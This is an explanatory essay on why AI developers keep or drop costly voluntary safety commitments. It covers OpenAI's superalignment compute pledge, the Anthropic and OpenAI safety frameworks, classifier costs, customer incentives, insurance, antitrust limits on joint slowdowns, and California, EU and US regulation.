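| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |
| Sharing safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Taking at least one of three measures to protect model weights | 5 |
| Testing for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |

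Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Protecting model weights costs money and does little to attract customers, and the average score for it was only 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies are too low to produce that average.) This pattern fits the break-even condition, but secrecy could also explain it, since describing defences may help a thief. Some companies also have few weights to protect because they mostly use others' models. The study records no costs, so it can't show how large a premium any company refused to pay.

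### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of its computing power to superintelligence alignment. The pledge was unusual because it named an amount. OpenAI also announced a "superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that its share of computing power never came close to 20%.

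OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year pledge. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that this triggered no accountability mechanism. The evidence of a shortfall comes mainly from unnamed sources and a departing manager, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it fell short.

The pledge would have been hard to enforce because OpenAI set no schedule for it. The company could have given the team almost nothing in the first year and still argued that it would catch up by 2027. Processors used by the team could not also serve customers or train the next model, so the pledge became more expensive to keep whenever processors were scarce.

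### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Many developers have also published safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they will add as their models become more dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some of the updates made a company's commitments depend on what its competitors do.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

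Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment had no upper limit on cost, because if the company couldn't build adequate safeguards, it would have to stop until it could.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for the first time. The version of its safety policy that took effect that month no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that weapons-makers were more likely to get help by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The change may have been sensible, but it made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic had to meet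 it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its pledge to pause, Semafor reported. An executive said making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, calls this a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

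Anthropic (2026) also gave cost and feasibility as reasons. It had introduced ASL-3 unilaterally "at reasonable costs", but thought this might not hold for the safeguards that more capable models would need. For example, it cited RAND's assessment that protection against the most capable state hackers was currently impossible and would likely require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates further duties. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

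| Situation | What Anthropic promises to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay if necessary |
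| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these duties requires a delay even when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when competition makes safety most expensive. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations.

The duties may soon matter in practice. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated research, basing this on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning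 threshold in July. Whether Anthropic must delay may therefore depend on how far ahead it thinks it is and how careful it thinks its competitors are.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered the February rewrite a broken promise, and that some concluded developers' safety commitments were worthless. Anthropic could answer that a promise it couldn't keep would have been worth even less. But people had relied on the old policy because it committed the company before anyone knew what keeping the commitment would require.

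The change partly supports the idea that developers have a limit on cost, since Anthropic kept the safeguards it found affordable and withdrew its promise of more expensive ones. However, Anthropic did not name a percentage, and it would accept a longer delay if it had a clear lead. The limit seems to depend on what competitors do, as it does in the ten-firm example.

### Safeguards that developers kept

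Anthropic has kept its weapons classifiers since May 2025, although an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run its models. In its current policy, it promises classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. This is the clearest case of a developer keeping an AI safety commitment with a published cost. But the added computing fell to about 1% within a year, so we don't know how long Anthropic would have kept the classifiers at the higher overhead.

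Other promises have no published cost. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of matching the combined ability of all participants in its public bug bounties to find weaknesses in its classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it reached this goal in October, almost three months early.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a more expensive step, a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published that month, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders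 with access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in February but paused releases in November, which complicates any simple account of a company abandoning safety under competition. It paused without changing its written policy, and still listed the July version as current on December 2. However, a company that pauses without a binding promise can resume whenever it likes, and a pause on general release does not in itself stop it from training new models or using them internally. The cost will depend on how long the pause lasts and how many customers choose a competitor's newer model in the meantime.

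### Whether business customers will pay for safety

A developer could keep paying for safety without losing money if its customers paid enough extra for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models this possibility with one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its system. In its example, the businesses are travel agencies with AI chatbots, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation.

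The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for travellers. In a simple version of the model, an agency's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples the provider collects and *k* is the number the agency adds. The cost would fall to *a* if training were perfect, and *b* reflects how expensive accidents are. Each agency knows its own business better than the provider does, so the square root makes 100 of the provider's examples only as helpful to an agency as 10 of its own, although the provider's examples help every agency at once.

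Competition leads agencies to train their chatbots more than would maximise the combined profits of the provider and the agencies. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. If two agencies do some of their own training and sell fairly similar trips (0.8 on the model's similarity scale from 0 to 1), each aims for 29% more safety data than would maximise joint profits. With five agencies, each aims for 91% more.

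However, adding competitors can reduce safety. Each of five agencies sharing a market aims for 20% less safety data than each of two would, because it sells less and earns less from avoiding accidents. Competition makes firms spend more on safety than they would if they decided together, but it also leaves them with less money to spend.

The provider may spend too little on training, even if only the industry's interests count. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $1 million and save its customers $1.5 million. If it can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it gets back $750,000, less than the training costs, so it won't do the training. The customers would gain by covering the whole cost together, but each negotiates its fee separately.

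In the model, the agencies are identical and have only one provider to choose from, so customers can't leave a developer that charges 10% more, as Leike worries they would. Suppose instead that a safer AI model costs each business $10,000 a year more than a competing one. A bank that expects it to prevent $15,000 of damage will pay, but a games company that expects to save $2,000 will switch. A provider can therefore recover its safety spending more easily if its customers are like the bank than if they are like the games company.

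An AI developer's customers have little reason to pay for a classifier that stops a stranger from making a biological weapon. The economic model covers only everyday mistakes, not catastrophic risks. When those mistakes harm the businesses using AI, those businesses may repay the developer for much of the safety premium. The developer needs another reason to pay for preventing harm to anyone else.

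### What insurance could change

A developer that caused a catastrophe could owe far more in damages than it was worth. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because the courts can't collect the rest. Say a developer worth $200 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $500 million of harm a year. But the developer would save an average of only $100 million a year of its own money, so it would refuse to pay for the safeguard.

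If the developer had to insure against the whole $1 trillion, an insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge $500 million a year less once the developer adopted the safeguard, for a net saving of $200 million a year. No ordinary insurer could pay out $1 trillion, so a real policy would have a limit and provide only part of this incentive.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that the law should require large AI developers to insure themselves against catastrophic risks. The requirement would exclude routine accidents, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give companies reasons to prevent them. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures. Members of a mutual help pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to check each other's precautions, as nuclear utilities do.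 The law would bar developers from using captives, which are insurers they own themselves, because the risk would stay with the developer.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Insurers limit this effect by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the riskiest. But Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to adopt safety measures just for show. AI catastrophes would be especially hard to price because insurers have no past claims from which to estimate their frequency.

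Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research. The paper concludes that developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer without a legal mandate. Insurance could change what developers are willing to pay for, but it is not yet evidence that they will pay voluntarily.

### Agreements to slow down

If all the leading developers accepted the same delay, none would lose customers to the others. Suppose two developers would each lose $1 billion by delaying together, while one that delayed alone would lose $5 billion. A developer willing to spend $2 billion on safety would join a shared delay but would not delay alone. The developers could agree to delay together, but competition law restricts agreements between competitors that could deprive customers of better or cheaper products.

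On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The allegation doesn't establish that such public statements break the law, but the risk of being sued over them adds to the cost of cooperating.

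Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Their views are partly compatible, because a developer can improve its classifiers or invite outside evaluators without consulting competitors. A waiver matters more for measures that a company would adopt only if its competitors did the same, such as a shared delay.

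Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance could specify which discussions are safe without giving companies general permission to cooperate. An exemption would remove more of the legal risk, but companies might use it to protect their profits.

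Dutch supermarkets raised chicken welfare separately after the competition authority objected to their joint plan, but each chain could check the labels in its competitors' shops to see whether they were doing the same. An AI developer can't easily see how much computing power a competitor uses for safety or whether that competitor has delayed an unannounced model.

Developers can also coordinate through conditional public promises, without a private agreement. Anthropic promises to match competitors' strong safeguards in some circumstances. If every developer made the same promise and could verify the others' safeguards, they might all raise their standards together, or they might equally all wait for someone else to begin. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, a competitor's weak safeguards could lead OpenAI to weaken its own.

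### What the law requires and what remains voluntary

Some precautions that began as voluntary commitments are now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. New York has passed similar requirements in its RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

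| Measure | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Required in California |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required in California and the EU |
| Assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Required in the EU; in California, developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Giving outside evaluators access like an employee's | Voluntary |
| Spending a fixed share of computing on safety research | Voluntary |
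| Delaying a release because safeguards aren't ready | Largely voluntary, though the EU can restrict a model's access to its market |

Penalties differ widely between California and the EU. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue a company could lose by delaying a major model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. A fine of that size could make a costly safeguard worthwhile if the developer expected the Commission to impose it.

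California's law could make a company's voluntary promises binding, since a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. But Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has a compliance framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework for the California and EU rules and says that its main safety policy includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This probably makes it easier for the companies to change their voluntary promises. A company that had to defend every ambitious goal in court might also promise less.

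The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. That threat could give companies a reason to comply, but only if they expect compliance to prevent regulation or violations to bring it about.

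Members of Congress had made three major AI proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
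| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Amodei also wants a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit the pace of development. A developer that already pays for such measures would gain if its competitors had to pay too, as would DNA suppliers that already screen orders. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to his proposal, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Until then, a developer that slowed down for safety would still bear the cost of any customers it lost.
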